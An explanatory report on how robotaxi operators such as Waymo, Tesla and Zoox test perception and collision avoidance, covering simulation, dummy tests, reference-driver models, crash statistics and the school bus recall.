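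*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes a similar separation. Engineers first assess a hazard using only the details that affect how bad the consequences would be, such as the depth of the pit and the car's speed. They add details that could cause the failure, such as rain or low sun, when they validate the finished system.

### Turning "small child" into a set of tests

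| Variable | Five values to test |
|---|---|
| Height | 0.75, 0.85, 1, 1.2 and 1.4 m |
| Posture | Standing, running, crouching, sitting, lying |
| Clothing | Ordinary, dark, raincoat, bulky costume, costume that hides the legs |
| Share of the body hidden | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent |
| Distance from an adult | Holding hands, 1 m, 3 m, 10 m, no adult nearby |

These five variables give 3,125 combinations, and five approach speeds bring the total to 15,625 again. Costumes were already a concern around Halloween 2015, when *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Google's project, which later became Waymo, was teaching its prototype cars to recognise children in unfamiliar outfits.

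Some values interact. In the earlier camera example, a toddler lying down at 34 m is only about 10 pixels high, about a quarter of the height when standing. The software may treat a child and the adult holding their hand as a single object, and then need time to start a new track when the child lets go.

The expected response also changes. If a parked car hides 90 per cent of a child, it would be unreasonable to require every sensor to detect the child from 34 m away. That test should instead check whether the robotaxi is already driving slowly enough for a street where children might be hidden.

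### Choosing among 15,625 combinations

Operators can start with an easy case, such as a fenced pit at noon in dry weather, and change one thing at a time. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) adds just one triggering condition in its first round of analysis because this makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. Testing four changes to each of six variables takes 25 tests, including the easy case. But these tests never combine changes to two variables, such as darkness and missing cones.

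A more efficient design also needs only 25 tests but includes every possible pair of values. There are 375 such pairs, and each test covers 15 of them. Covering every combination of three values takes 125 tests. If the car fails only when a pit is unmarked, unlit and full of water, the 25-test design has a one in five chance of including that combination.

Operators can also choose tests according to how often conditions occur on real roads. They get these frequencies from fleet recordings, but the conditions are often linked. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters with pits happen in heavy rain, and in 1 per cent of encounters the pit has no markers left standing. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 5,000 encounters. But storms knock over cones. If one in ten pits encountered in heavy rain has no markers left standing, the two coincide once in 500 encounters.

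Operators should test severe conditions even when they are rare. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations of conditions as "unlikely", because unlikely things happen often across a large fleet. An operator may therefore test an unmarked pit with someone in it more often than its frequency alone would justify.

After the first results, engineers can concentrate their tests near the boundary between success and failure. If the car stops for a particular pit at 25 mph but not at 40 mph, a test at 32 or 33 mph is more informative than another at 15 mph. Testing only near that boundary can miss another group of failures elsewhere, so some tests should still be random.

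### What the operators disclose

Outsiders know little about how each company combines these methods. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo said that its hazard analysis drew on ISO 26262, which rates a hazard by how likely it is, how severe it is and how well people can control it. Waymo's 2025 account of its AI describes a "Critic", software that flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings for engineers to use in training and testing. The Critic and the driving software build on the same model, so they could miss some of the same hazards. Waymo does not say how many hazards the Critic has missed.

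Tesla can learn from privately owned cars that use its driver-assistance system, because a driver who takes over may be correcting the system's mistake. In his post about grey kittens, Musk names one hazard the company is working on, but doesn't explain how Tesla found it or which other hazards it is working on.

Zoox's recall report does not show whether the company had listed heavy smoke as a hazard before its car drove into a fire scene in June 2026. UL had already used a fire scene, with a crowd and hoses in the street, as an example of a situation UL 4600 covers. The published accounts of the Chongqing accident also do not show whether Baidu had ever tested its cars with a fenced pit.

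None of the four companies appears to have published its full hazard list, or the share of hazards it found through analysis before a car met them. UL 4600 would not require them to. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a developer can follow the standard without publishing the technical contents of its safety case.

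## What do simulation and closed-course tests show, and what do they miss?

Testing all 15,625 versions of the open pit with a real car would take more than four years at ten runs a day. The operator would also have to start again whenever the software changed enough to affect the results. Operators therefore run most of their tests in simulation and use tracks and public roads to check the results. But a simulator can reveal errors only in the parts of the system that it runs.

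### From recordings to public roads

| Test | What is real | What is modelled | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recording | Sensor data and everyone's movements | Nothing, while the car keeps to its original path | Missed or mislabelled objects |
| Simulation with road users who react | The planning software | Other people's behaviour, and often perception | Bad predictions and decisions |
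| Simulation of raw sensor data | The perception and planning software | Light, surfaces, sensors and people | Missed objects and bad decisions, if the simulated data are accurate |
| Track test | The car, its sensors, its brakes and the road | Pedestrians (as dummies) and other staged hazards | Errors at any step from sensor to brakes |
| Supervised driving on public roads | Everything, until the safety driver takes over | What would have happened next | Errors that nobody thought of, if they happen often enough |

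Replay suits perception testing well because the sensor data are real. Engineers can play back a drive past a trench and check how early each version of the software detects it. Replay becomes unreliable once the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If it brakes earlier, a recorded vehicle behind cannot react and may drive through it. The recorded view also no longer matches the car's position. If the car moves 1 m sideways when it is 10 m from the corner of a parked van, its line of sight past that corner shifts by half a metre at a point 5 m beyond the van, which is more than a toddler's width. The recording may therefore hide a child whom the car's sensors would detect from the new position.

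Simulated road users who react to the car solve the first problem. But many simulators that include them skip the sensors and give the planner a perfect list of objects. These simulators can't reveal when the car would miss a child, because the child is always on the list, and they include a hole only if an engineer added it.

Engineers can imitate perception errors by deleting objects at random. But tracking can fill random gaps, whereas a real detector may miss the same child in every image. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) notes that some earlier test methods ignored perception or reduced it to a single correction factor.

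A more complete simulator calculates what the cameras and lidar would record and runs the real perception software on that data. This can reveal when the software fails to detect a child, if the software responds to the simulated child as it would to a real one.

Track tests also involve real brakes, tyres and processing delays. In Cruise's dummy test, the software detected the dummy but the car's mirror still hit it, so the run would have passed a test of detection alone.

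Public roads produce situations that no engineer planned, but dangerous ones are rare. When a safety driver takes over, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) combines these simulated collisions with real ones. In three of the events, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo car at low speed just after it had stopped. If the simulator models people poorly, it may predict a collision that would not have happened, or miss one that would have.

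### Where Waymo's 13,000 scenarios come from

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing programme covers conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running into the road or through a red light. It does not cover open pits, floods, closed lanes or sensor failures. Waymo says it uses other methods for the hazards the programme leaves out.

Engineers first list combinations of road user types, positions and manoeuvres, then discard those that cannot lead to a collision. They compare the rest with US crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers' crashes and near-crashes, dashcam videos and Waymo's driving data.

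To prepare for San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with its scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked at how the two cities differed. Its cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 people within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in Chandler. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

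Most scenarios start as recordings from a track, where staff act out the scene in front of a car's sensors. Mannequins replace people when the scene is too dangerous. Engineers can change the speeds or positions of the other road users in simulation to turn a safe encounter into a near-collision. They build some scenes, such as those at high speed or with trams, entirely in software. The simulator also gives each part of the driving software a realistic processing time, set at the 95th percentile of the times measured on the road.

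The San Francisco and Phoenix set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo checked the set against 419 simulated collisions from supervised driving in which another road user had started the conflict. The set did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but the review suggests that even a systematic list misses many conflicts that occur on real streets.

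### The reference driver

Waymo compares its software with a simulated human called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". To estimate how quickly such a driver responds, Waymo's researchers examined recordings of ordinary US drivers in rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They excluded drivers who had looked away or were drowsy, which left 36 events. In each one they marked the first surprising evidence, such as an unexpected brake light, and the moment when the danger had become clear. They then fitted the line

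T = 0.63 + 0.47r

where r is the time in seconds between those two moments, and T is the response time in seconds from the first evidence until the car begins to slow or swerve. If the danger is obvious at once, r is zero and the driver responds in 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become clear, the response takes about 1.6 seconds.

The correlation between r and the response time was 0.55, so the line explains only about 30 per cent of the variation between events. All 36 events involved a vehicle ahead, and none involved a pedestrian. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the value of 0.63, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

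NIEON has two advantages over any real driver. It never looks away, and it does not have to choose a manoeuvre, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome.

NIEON is a less demanding standard for caution. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a driver's ability to stay out of a conflict from the ability to escape one. The comparison with NIEON measures only the ability to escape. Kusano and colleagues mention that when a new software version slowed down earlier for pedestrians, NIEON also began to respond at a different time, which suggests that NIEON inherits the robotaxi's approach to the conflict. Critics of Waymo's 14 mph estimate for Santa Monica objected to the same assumption.

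In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver constantly predicts what other road users will do. When events differ from those predictions, "surprise" builds up, and once the surprise passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. In one example, the car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move its foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

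The model reproduces human failures as well as successes. In one driving-simulator experiment, an oncoming car headed straight for the participants at a shallow angle, and most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82.3 per cent of its runs, and in 51.6 per cent when the researchers let it consider ten times as many manoeuvres. How hard it is for a robotaxi to beat such a model therefore depends partly on a setting the developers choose.

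Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict. That could answer the critics if the model chose its own speed when approaching a school instead of using the robotaxi's. But Schumann and colleagues compared it with human drivers only in conflicts between vehicles, and Waymo's announcement doesn't include results comparing its cars with ReD. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test how the model behaves around children.

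### What counts as passing

Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. Its software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON in every group, and also across all vehicle scenarios and all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. It has to match NIEON on two counts:

- the number of collisions, leaving out those in which the car was stationary or was hit only from behind
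- the number of collisions likely enough to cause a serious injury.

For the second count, the threshold is a 10 per cent risk of serious injury for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, 5 per cent for a collision between vehicles, and 1.5 per cent for a child on foot. Waymo set the child threshold lower because its formula for injury risk did not account for a pedestrian's age, and the front of a car is more likely to hit more vulnerable parts of a child's body.

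The software can hit a child and still pass. Waymo estimates that an attentive human would also have hit the girl in Santa Monica, and harder, so that collision would have counted as a draw on the first measure and possibly a win on the second. Results can also offset each other within a group, which has about 370 scenarios on average. If the software hit five people whom NIEON would have avoided, and avoided five whom NIEON would have hit, the group would pass.

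The choice of scenarios also limits what a pass can show about missed children. Waymo concentrates on conflicts that an attentive human might or might not avoid, because very easy and unavoidable ones do not distinguish good responses from bad ones. A child standing in plain view on an empty street is an easy case for NIEON, but a robotaxi that failed to detect the child would cause an avoidable collision. Kusano and colleagues say Waymo looks for such failures by other means, including hazard analysis and simulated drives based on past recordings.

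The tests also do not cover every way a pedestrian can look, because that would take hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo assumes that one pedestrian can represent others, and relies on separate tests of its perception software to justify this. Public detectors miss children much more often than adults, so the assumption needs particularly good evidence for children, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the perception results.

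### The published results

Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's software met both criteria before the driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They do not give separate figures for pedestrians or children, or say by how much the software outperformed NIEON.

In one group of simulated scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, a new version of Waymo's system had more collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The new version had only one more collision than NIEON, and Waymo accepted it because it still passed and was more cautious. A car that passes very close to people can therefore score better than one that tries to stop for them, so collision counts need interpretation.

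The engineering society SAE published a version of this work in April 2026. Kusano et al. (2026) again report on San Francisco and Phoenix. Their evaluation runs only in simulation, although many scenarios use sensor data from a track or a public road.

Scanlon and colleagues report numbers for a much smaller test. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and simulated Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

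| | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Preventing two more collisions out of 16 is weak evidence that Waymo's software is better, and the totals combine pedestrians and vehicles. Kusano and colleagues had already quoted the 84 per cent figure in 2022, before the comparison was published, so the software tested was probably several generations older than what Waymo's cars use now.

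### Does the simulator agree with the track?

Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo runs about 70 of its scenarios on a track with the same software it tested in simulation. The car drives itself at soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, and continues even if it hits one. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A simulated car that is ahead has braked later or less, so the simulator's errors tend to overstate the risk of a collision.

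This is useful evidence, and few operators have published anything as specific, but 70 scenarios are a small sample. If the simulator wrongly showed a safe outcome in 2 per cent of all scenarios, a random sample of 70 would include none of those errors about a quarter of the time. Comparing total collisions can also hide errors that cancel out. The check does not measure how far away the software detected each mannequin, so it tests simulated perception only indirectly.

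Random variation is a smaller problem. Waymo ran the same software through the whole evaluation about ten times, and the number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually varied by no more than 1.5 per cent of the group's size. In a group of 370 scenarios, that is five or six collisions, which is enough to affect the comparison if the software and NIEON have nearly the same number of collisions.

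### Dummy tests of ordinary cars

Independent organisations also run cars at child-sized dummies, but they test driver-assistance systems, not robotaxis. These systems brake if a human driver fails to. The organisations' methods are still informative because they are public and use the same kind of dummy.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has used its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) since January. In one scenario, a child steps out from behind an obstruction. MathWorks, which sells software for simulating the tests, lists this scenario among the few that run both by day and at night. Euro NCAP (2026) also tells laboratories to vary some scenarios, for instance by making an adult dummy cross at 8 km/h or start from a different position. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one exact test.

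In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs a similar test. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes a child dummy that runs into the road from behind parked vehicles while a car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. IIHS runs this test only in daylight and uses adult dummies in its night tests, so the ratings do not measure how well a car detects a child at night, when detection is harder.

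A dummy's clothes can affect whether a car brakes for it. IIHS's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. In a separate study, IIHS dressed an adult dummy in several outfits and drove three 2023 models towards it at 25 mph in the dark, with different levels of street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all runs but one, as Zino reported in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the clothing had reflective material.

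The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's standard night-time test. A good result with one dummy in one outfit can therefore be a poor guide to performance with other clothing. The study did not include a child dummy, and neither did a recent track test of 2024 and 2025 models by the motoring organisation AAA.

### The school bus test in Austin

In June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, the campaign group the Dawn Project staged a test in the city of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). As the Tesla accelerated to 25 mph, a school bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm. A volunteer then moved a child-sized dummy into the car's path. The Tesla did not stop for the bus and hit the dummy in all eight runs, according to Streetsblog USA (2025). NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla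 robotaxis prepare for launch* reported six failures in six runs at a demonstration in Austin, which may have been part of the same event. The Dawn Project (2025) had reported similar results from its own tests in February.

The Dawn Project, which organised the test, was founded by Dan O'Dowd, who runs a company that offers competing software, according to CleanTechnica (2025). InsideEVs' *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* describes the group as openly opposed to Tesla's system. Carscoops objected that the system is meant for a fully attentive driver, who should have braked. That is a fair reason not to use the result to predict real collisions, but it does not explain why the software failed.

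Eight hits in eight runs are unlikely to be bad luck. If the car had an even chance of stopping each time, the chance of eight failures in a row would be less than 1 in 200. But repeating a test cannot correct a flaw in its design. A car at 25 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so if the dummy appeared 10 m ahead, no car at that speed could have avoided it. In that case the Tesla's only failure would be passing the bus, which is serious and illegal but unrelated to detecting children.

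A better test would record the distance at which the dummy came into view, and include runs without the bus and runs with other makes of car. It would also use the robotaxis' version of the software.

### How a dummy differs from a child

Test dummies have to survive being hit, behave the same way every time and look roughly human to cameras, radar and lidar. Manufacturers are still improving them, and AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026) announced a new child dummy in June. But because a dummy behaves the same way every time, it cannot imitate how children change what they are doing.

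In one of Euro NCAP's adult scenarios, the dummy has 1.5 m to reach its set speed, which takes about 1.35 seconds if it accelerates evenly to 8 km/h. A child who accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches that speed in about 0.7 seconds, which gives the software half as much time to recognise the start of a run. However, the dummy doesn't glance at a ball or lean forward before it moves, as a child might. A robotaxi's prediction software could use those clues, so in that respect the test may be harder than real life.

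A standard dummy also does not trip, crouch or let go of an adult's hand. The toddler in Noe Valley fell in front of a Waymo car, and a dummy that stays upright cannot reproduce that fall. Engineers could lay a dummy on the road, but this would test only whether the software detects a child lying down, not whether the tracker follows a child through the fall.

Simulation can supply those movements, for example by animating a digital child with recordings of real children at play, but the child's appearance is then the weak point. If Waymo uses the same few mannequins in thousands of scenarios, its software may get very good at detecting those mannequins without getting as good at detecting real children. Engineers can check for this using recordings of real children that the cars passed safely, by comparing how early the software detects a real child and a mannequin of the same height at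 the same distance.

### Simulating a pit

A pit is easy to draw and hard to simulate correctly. At 34 m, the lidar in the earlier example places only about one scan line on the pit's far wall. Small shortcuts in the simulator can remove this evidence or exaggerate it:

- If a designer paints a dark rectangle on a flat road, the simulated camera records a pit but the lidar measures sound asphalt.
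- If the designer cuts a hole and leaves out its walls, the lidar gets no reflections from it, and real software may ignore such a gap.
- If the simulator treats each laser pulse as an infinitely thin line, the edge of the hole is too sharp. A beam 0.1° wide covers about 6 cm at 34 m, half the height of the visible strip of wall, so a real pulse may hit the near edge and the far wall at once.

Light matters just as much for the cameras. The pit's visible wall faces the approaching car, so when the sun is behind the car, it lights that wall and the pit may appear as a bright band. When the sun is ahead, the wall is in shadow and the band is dark. A simulator with the wrong shadows could test the car on a pit that looks unlike any real one.

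### Generative simulators

Since 2026, Waymo has also used a neural network to create simulated worlds. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar data, according to Waymo (2026). Engineers can change the car's path, the road layout, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users, and can set the weather or create a whole scene by describing it in words. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model can also turn dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

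Waymo's new model could ease two of the problems with older methods. Waymo says that simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the car leaves the recorded route, while its new model keeps the scene consistent. A Waymo spokeswoman also told Transport Topics that the model can produce situations the fleet has never observed. An engineer could take one dashcam video of an open trench and have the model generate the same trench at dusk, in rain or without cones.

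But such a model produces what is plausible given its training data, which may not be physically correct. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, but Waymo had to train it further to produce lidar data for Waymo's own sensors. If the lidar data in that training contained few holes, the model might draw a convincing hole in the camera image and still generate lidar points for a nearly flat road. A person watching the video would probably not notice the mismatch.

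Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement, as The Decoder pointed out. One useful check would be to drive a sensor-equipped car towards a real trench, generate the same scene with the model and run the same perception software on both. Suppose the software detected the generated trench from 40 m but the real one only from 20 m. A car travelling at 40 mph, which needs 34 m to stop, would then pass the simulated test but drive into the real trench.

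A trench dug for testing doesn't have to be dangerous, because a shallow one looks the same as a deep one until the car is too close to stop from 25 mph. An operator could dig one 2 m long and 30 cm deep on a track, put mannequins and cones around it, and drive towards it by day and at night with a safety driver ready to brake. Neither Waymo's published collision avoidance results nor the dummy tests of ordinary cars included an open pit.

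## How do operators judge that a failure is rare enough and that a fix works?

A robotaxi that stops for every mannequin on a track may still hit a child on the road once in many millions of miles. The operator has to judge whether that rate is low enough before it launches a service, and, after a failure, whether new software has removed the problem without causing another. Both judgements are hard because the worst events are so rare that the operator may never have recorded one.

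### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet hits children at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives N miles without hitting one is e^(−rN). Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is very close to 3, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is

r ≈ 3/N

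By the rule of three, if no events occur in N miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about three events per N miles.

Cruise estimated that its cars would hit a child once in 300 million miles. To support that estimate with road driving alone, the cars would have had to cover about 900 million miles without hitting a child. Hitting no children in their first million driverless miles could rule out only rates above one such collision per 333,000 miles.

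Even a fleet as safe as Cruise claimed would probably fail this test. If it hit an average of one child per 300 million miles, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving 900 million miles without a collision. If it had one collision, it would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles in total to pass.

Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, 900 million miles would take four and a half years. The software would change many times in that time, and miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the new one is at least as good.

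The rule also works for encounters. A car that has passed 3,000 open pits and detected every one probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. That count is a much better measure of pit detection than the fleet's total mileage, because most of those miles involve no pits.

### Shortcuts and their assumptions

Operators can reach an estimate sooner by measuring events that are more common than collisions, such as near misses. Cruise's 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians included five collisions, or about one in 220. An operator could estimate the collision rate of a new software version from its near misses if that ratio stayed the same, but it may change. A car that fails to detect a child does not brake or swerve, so it may record nothing unusual before it hits one.

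Simulated results depend on the simulator being accurate, and the simulated crashes may not include the kinds that robotaxis would cause. Waymo reports that in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it. This is good evidence that the software does not make those drivers' mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it avoids mistakes people seldom make, such as driving into wet concrete.

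An exposure estimate breaks the rate into parts:

r = k × m × c

where k is the number of times per mile that a child steps into the car's path, m is the probability that the car fails to respond in time, and c is the probability that such a failure ends in a collision. Suppose a child steps out once in 100,000 miles, the car responds too late once in 300 such encounters, and one late response in ten ends in a collision. The result is one collision per 300 million miles, the same as Cruise's figure, though it is not publicly known whether Cruise calculated it this way.

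An operator needs far less driving to measure each part than to measure the collision rate directly, but errors in the parts multiply. If all three numbers are actually twice as high as estimated, the car hits a child once in 37.5 million miles. The calculation is also wrong if the parts are linked. At dusk, for instance, the software may respond late more often, and a late response may also be more likely to end in a collision.

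### Waymo's record compared with human drivers

Injuries of all kinds are common enough to count directly. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
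|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages. Waymo publishes its own intervals as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table are instead calculated from the counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. They are slightly too narrow because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the human figures.

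Waymo's reported reductions in injury crashes have barely changed as its cars have driven more miles. At the end of 2025, it reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo's summary.

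The insurers' institute IIHS published its own comparison in July 2026. It found that over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Clubic reported.

Individual crash reports also support Waymo's claims. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one, the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and plausibly shared the blame.

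### What the average can hide about children

Waymo's results do not include a separate figure for children. The 93 per cent reduction for pedestrians is not a reliable estimate for children, because most injured pedestrians are probably adults.

If 5 per cent of the 93 crashes expected from human drivers injured a child, that would be between four and five crashes. If all seven of Waymo's crashes had injured a child, its cars would have had about 50 per cent more of these crashes than human drivers, and the overall reduction would still be 93 per cent. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published total cannot rule it out.

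Even if only one of the seven crashes had injured a child, that would not establish that Waymo's cars are safer for children than human drivers are. The 95 per cent interval would run from almost zero to 5.6 such crashes, a range that includes the four or five expected from human drivers.

Time of day also complicates the comparison. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for where its cars drive, but says it lacks the data to adjust them for when the cars drive. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than other traffic does, they meet fewer children per mile.

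The reduction in injury crashes also varied widely by city and type of crash. It was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 48 per cent for rear-end crashes. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', although this may be an early result from few miles. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

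These statistics leave out some failures. Waymo's incidents involving floodwater and stopped school buses injured nobody, and those involving closed freeway lanes are excluded because the comparison covers only surface streets. An empty robotaxi falling into an empty pit would not add to the number of injury crashes either. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a similar objection from Philip Koopman, who argued that such dashboards can work as public relations that plays down edge cases.

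### Is the comparison fair?

Critics also object to the human benchmark, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that Waymo's advantage over this group mostly reflects good automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's traffic. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking, so this comparison addresses much of the objection. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re and describes it as still under peer review.

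The correction for unreported crashes may also bias the comparison. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo raises its figure for human drivers accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Empty cars also lower the injury count, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent. Passengers make little difference to the pedestrian figure, since an empty car can injure a pedestrian just as badly.

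Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the vehicles are probably "quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where operators currently allow them to drive. William Riggs considers the best systems safer than people but would not say the same of the whole industry. Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, called his company's data "quite conclusive" when comparing its cars with average drivers in its cities.

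Kusano's claim is well supported for injuries in general. But Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately, and that it does not use the comparison to decide whether a new version is safe enough. The figures combine every version that has carried passengers, so a fault in the latest one could go unnoticed in the total. David Harkey, president of IIHS, warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, Infobae reported.

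### Checking that a fix does not break something else

When engineers change the software, they run regression tests, which repeat old scenarios to see whether anything has got worse. They investigate any scenario that the old version passed and the new one fails. Without this step, a developer might release a change that improves the detection of children in costumes but makes the car miss children in dark coats.

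A fix can cause more failures than it prevents if it makes the car slightly worse at handling common situations. Suppose a fix removes 90 per cent of failures in a situation that a car meets once in a million miles, but causes a new failure in one of every 1,000 encounters with something the car meets every 100 miles. Over a million miles, the fix prevents at most one failure and causes ten.

Regression tests can detect only what their scenarios include and their pass criteria measure. For example, a scenario that ends as soon as the car stops for a school bus cannot show that the car would drive on too early.

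### The school bus recall

Waymo's cars have long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Based on these predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault appeared only with this release.

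This is a typical regression, because each part may have worked when engineers tested it separately. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's tests included a bus that stayed stopped long enough to reveal the fault.

In Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six such incidents in the city since May. The new prediction method could not have caused any that happened before the August release.

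Waymo noticed the problem through its own monitoring. The first event it later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the software. Engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

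Austin's school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he did not give the rates behind that claim.

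The district said at least five incidents happened after Waymo first told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that does not explain the incidents in 2026.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This preliminary account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

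The November update could have worked as intended here, since the car stopped and waited for an answer. A regression test of the driving software alone would not reveal this failure, because a person made the mistake. To find it, Waymo would have to test the whole exchange, including the images the assistant receives and the time available to answer.

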